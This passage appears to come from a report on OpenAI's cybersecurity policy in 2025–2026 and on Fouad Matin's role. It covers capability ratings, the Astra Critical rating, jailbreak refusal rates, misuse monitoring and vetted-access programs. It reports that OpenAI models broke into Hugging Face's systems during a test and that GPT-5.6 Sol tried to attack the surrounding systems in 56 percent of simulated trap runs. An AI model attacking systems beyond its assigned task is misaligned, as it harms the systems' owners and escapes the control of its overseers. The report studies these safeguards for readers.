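A sandbox limits the harm an agent does by mistake or under a stranger's influence, but it does little to stop a user who wants to attack someone, because that user can run the agent without a sandbox. By the end of 2025, Matin was speaking publicly for OpenAI about this danger. The company had to decide how much hacking ability to offer everyone and how to give more of it to the people who defend computer systems.

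### How OpenAI rates hacking ability

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to rate dangerous capabilities and decide what safeguards each rating requires. The two ratings that matter for hacking are High and Critical.

In the 2025 version, a model rates High if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many cyberattacks people can carry out. It might do this by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

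OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Such a model could do an expert team's work for someone with no expertise, whereas a model at the High level makes attackers faster.

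OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened", so a rating under these definitions is less exact than a test score.

### The December 2025 interview

On December 10, 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to reach a High level of cybersecurity risk. Matin discussed the warning in an interview for the Axios article *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI did not say when it expected the first such model, but it was already planning as though each new model could reach that level. It also promised to create the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced defenders.

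The main published evidence was a rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores of 27 percent for GPT-5 in August and 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But these challenges are built to have a solution, and usually nobody is watching for the intruder, so the scores are little evidence of how a model would do against a company with a security team.

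Matin told Axios that the "forcing function" was the models' ability to work for extended periods. A model that can work for hours can try one approach after another until something works. The same ability lets Codex finish long programming jobs, so OpenAI could hardly remove it through training.

Matin thought brute-force attacks of this kind were easier to defend against, saying, "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". His claim is plausible for an attacker that makes thousands of attempts, since each one can leave a trace.

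In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test for which researchers had turned off safety guardrails. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, OpenAI did not notice the dayslong intrusion until after someone had notified the FBI. That reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring. The incident only partly tests Matin's remark about defended targets catching brute-force attacks, because Axios described a sophisticated, multistep attack and did not report when Hugging Face detected it.

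### From High to Critical

The forecast came true in February 2026, two months after the interview, when OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

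The evidence for the rating was much stronger than a capture-the-flag score. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it discovered along the way. In separate assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A lower rating would be hard to defend after those results, although two kinds of product are arguably not "many" systems.

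OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's general release on September 3, two days after the rating. The framework allows a release if OpenAI judges that its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, and for a Critical model it also requires stronger safeguards during development. Axios's 2025 description of Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly was therefore too simple.

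As one safeguard, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some jailbreaks still succeeded, OpenAI also relied on separate classifiers that check for misuse and on closer monitoring of accounts it considered risky.

OpenAI also had to guard against the model acting without permission, as had happened at Hugging Face. It set traps in a simulated version of a hacking test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. In runs without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around Auto-review, the AI reviewer for Codex, after a rejection. The results are encouraging, but they come from simulations that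 OpenAI designed.

OpenAI expected the stricter safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, more often than it wanted them to in the long run.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

Defenders and attackers often need the same help from a model. A company that has fixed a security flaw may want a working attack to test the fix, and a criminal may want the same attack to use against companies that haven't fixed the flaw. A model can't reliably distinguish between them from the request alone.

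In early 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives verified security defenders fewer refusals on security work than other users get. Individuals verify their identity through a ChatGPT page, and companies apply for their teams through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

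According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 7, 2026), approved users run into fewer classifier blocks when they look for flaws, analyze malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs, write rules to detect intruders or check that a fix works. OpenAI still blocks help with stealing passwords, hiding from defenders, keeping control of a hacked system, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

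OpenAI illustrated the levels with a flaw that was already public. When a user asked for a program demonstrating how to exploit it, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the program, along with a vulnerable server to test it on. But when the user asked it to try the attack on a live website, it declined and offered to help check systems the user owned.

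GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that request too. It prepared the attack for the live site and tested it on a local server. The output includes the test computer's name, "fouad-rsc-poc", which suggests that Matin set up the demonstration. The post credits only OpenAI as its author.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be better at hacking, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defenders. The Cyber model was for specialists whose authorized work still ran into refusals, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These specialists had to pass stronger verification and accept closer controls on their accounts.

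The example also shows the program's main weakness, which is that verification can establish who a user is but not whether they have permission to attack a particular website. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether their work was authorized. It planned to improve its monitoring and its limits on approved uses. Confirming authorization is harder for OpenAI than it was with Indent, because the reviewers who approved temporary permissions through Indent worked for the company that owned the system.

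Because monitoring also requires seeing what users do, OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their data or who use the models through another company's platform, according to Help Net Security. These customers may have good reasons for keeping their data private, but OpenAI would have trouble noticing if one of them misused a Cyber model.

Verified accounts are also valuable to thieves. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, which is tricking someone into giving up a password. Organizations could confirm that their own login systems had this protection.

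In May 2026, according to AI Engineer's paraphrase, Matin said the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview was limited to defenders of critical infrastructure and distinguished it from Trusted Access for developers who find and fix flaws. AI Engineer also describes Matin as an advocate of wider access for authorized security practitioners.

### How many defenders should get access

OpenAI and Anthropic at first took different approaches to access. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to its Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. OpenAI was trying to make its tools more widely available to defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported.

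OpenAI argued in its cybersecurity action plan that the leading American labs would not be the only ones with these capabilities for long, because techniques spread, competitors catch up and open models improve. It said defenders should therefore use the lead while it lasts. Security experts interviewed after the Hugging Face incident gave this argument some support, as they expected open models to be able to do the same within months. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Axios that removing an open model's guardrails was "trivial".

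Wide access also reaches people a short list would miss. Many important programs depend on small teams or volunteers, who are unlikely to be among the first 40 organizations. Even professionals at large companies had trouble getting help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

One argument for tighter limits is that every additional user might lie about their purpose or lose control of their account. Another is that attackers have an advantage in timing. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker only needs one target that hasn't installed it.

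Because these capabilities are spreading, tight limits on access can't work forever, but even a delay of a few months is valuable if the organizations with access use it to fix the most widely used software. The best case for OpenAI's approach is that different tools carry different risks. Many developers can use help reviewing their own code, while far fewer need a model that will attack a live website. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should be broad but "scale with trust".

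The two companies' practices were closer than the debate suggested. OpenAI offered trusted access widely but released its most permissive model only in a limited preview.

### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI expanded the program over the summer under the name Daybreak. In June, it began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This could protect customers who would never apply for access themselves. Those customers did not get direct access to the models, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

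In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. Blue was for defensive work and included GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced research, including checking whether a flaw can be exploited. In testing, that model responded to 95 percent of requests related to advanced security work. Both levels required identity checks, continuous monitoring and a binding user agreement. From September 1, every account also needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to log in.

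On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and said the model outperformed Astra on most security tasks. The table shows how access to the Cyber models changed over the year.

| Release in 2026 | Model | First users |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Highest level of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red |
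| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A small group within Daybreak Red |

Unlike the May model, GPT-6 Cyber was trained to be more skilled as well as to refuse less. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers in OpenAI's tests used it to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 previously unknown flaws. That was more than five times the number of Linux flaws exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Shao does not report how much time or computing each study used, so the increase may not be due entirely to the model.

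Developers and security researchers had already inspected Firefox and Linux for years, so these results clearly show that defenders have a lot to gain from the model. But someone who stole access to GPT-5.5-Cyber would mainly have gained a model that refused less, while someone who stole access to GPT-6 Cyber would also gain a more capable one, so it made sense for OpenAI to start with a small group.

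OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. It was also letting more organizations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasizes that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This matters more after the Hugging Face incident, but the safeguard still depends on users setting an honest scope.

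By then, OpenAI's rivals had similar programs. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. Google's Fairwind program offered vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. The companies now agreed on vetting users but still had to decide how many to approve and for what.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to approve more of them. Shao reports that the company saw security as an important way to sell more to businesses and had hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. OpenAI was therefore not a neutral judge of the case for wide access, though this doesn't make the case wrong.

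### Matin's role in 2026

Matin's latest known title is Cyber Team Lead, from the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair. The team's size and exact responsibilities are unclear. The May statement and the name of the test computer connect Matin to Trusted Access for Cyber, but neither shows who designed the program or who approves users.

Other people took over leadership of OpenAI's wider cyber work that year. In June, Clint Gibler announced in *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, an issue of his security newsletter tl;dr sec, that he had joined to "lead their Cyber efforts". Gibler came from Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code. Michael Aiello, who had been chief technology officer of the security company Secureworks and head of information security at Goldman Sachs, joined with him. The announcement does not mention Matin. He may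 lead one team within the effort that Gibler and Aiello run, but no public document confirms this.

In July, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework to rate Astra in August and September. It is not public whether Matin took on any of the team's work, and it is unclear whether Matin's title has changed since the conference.
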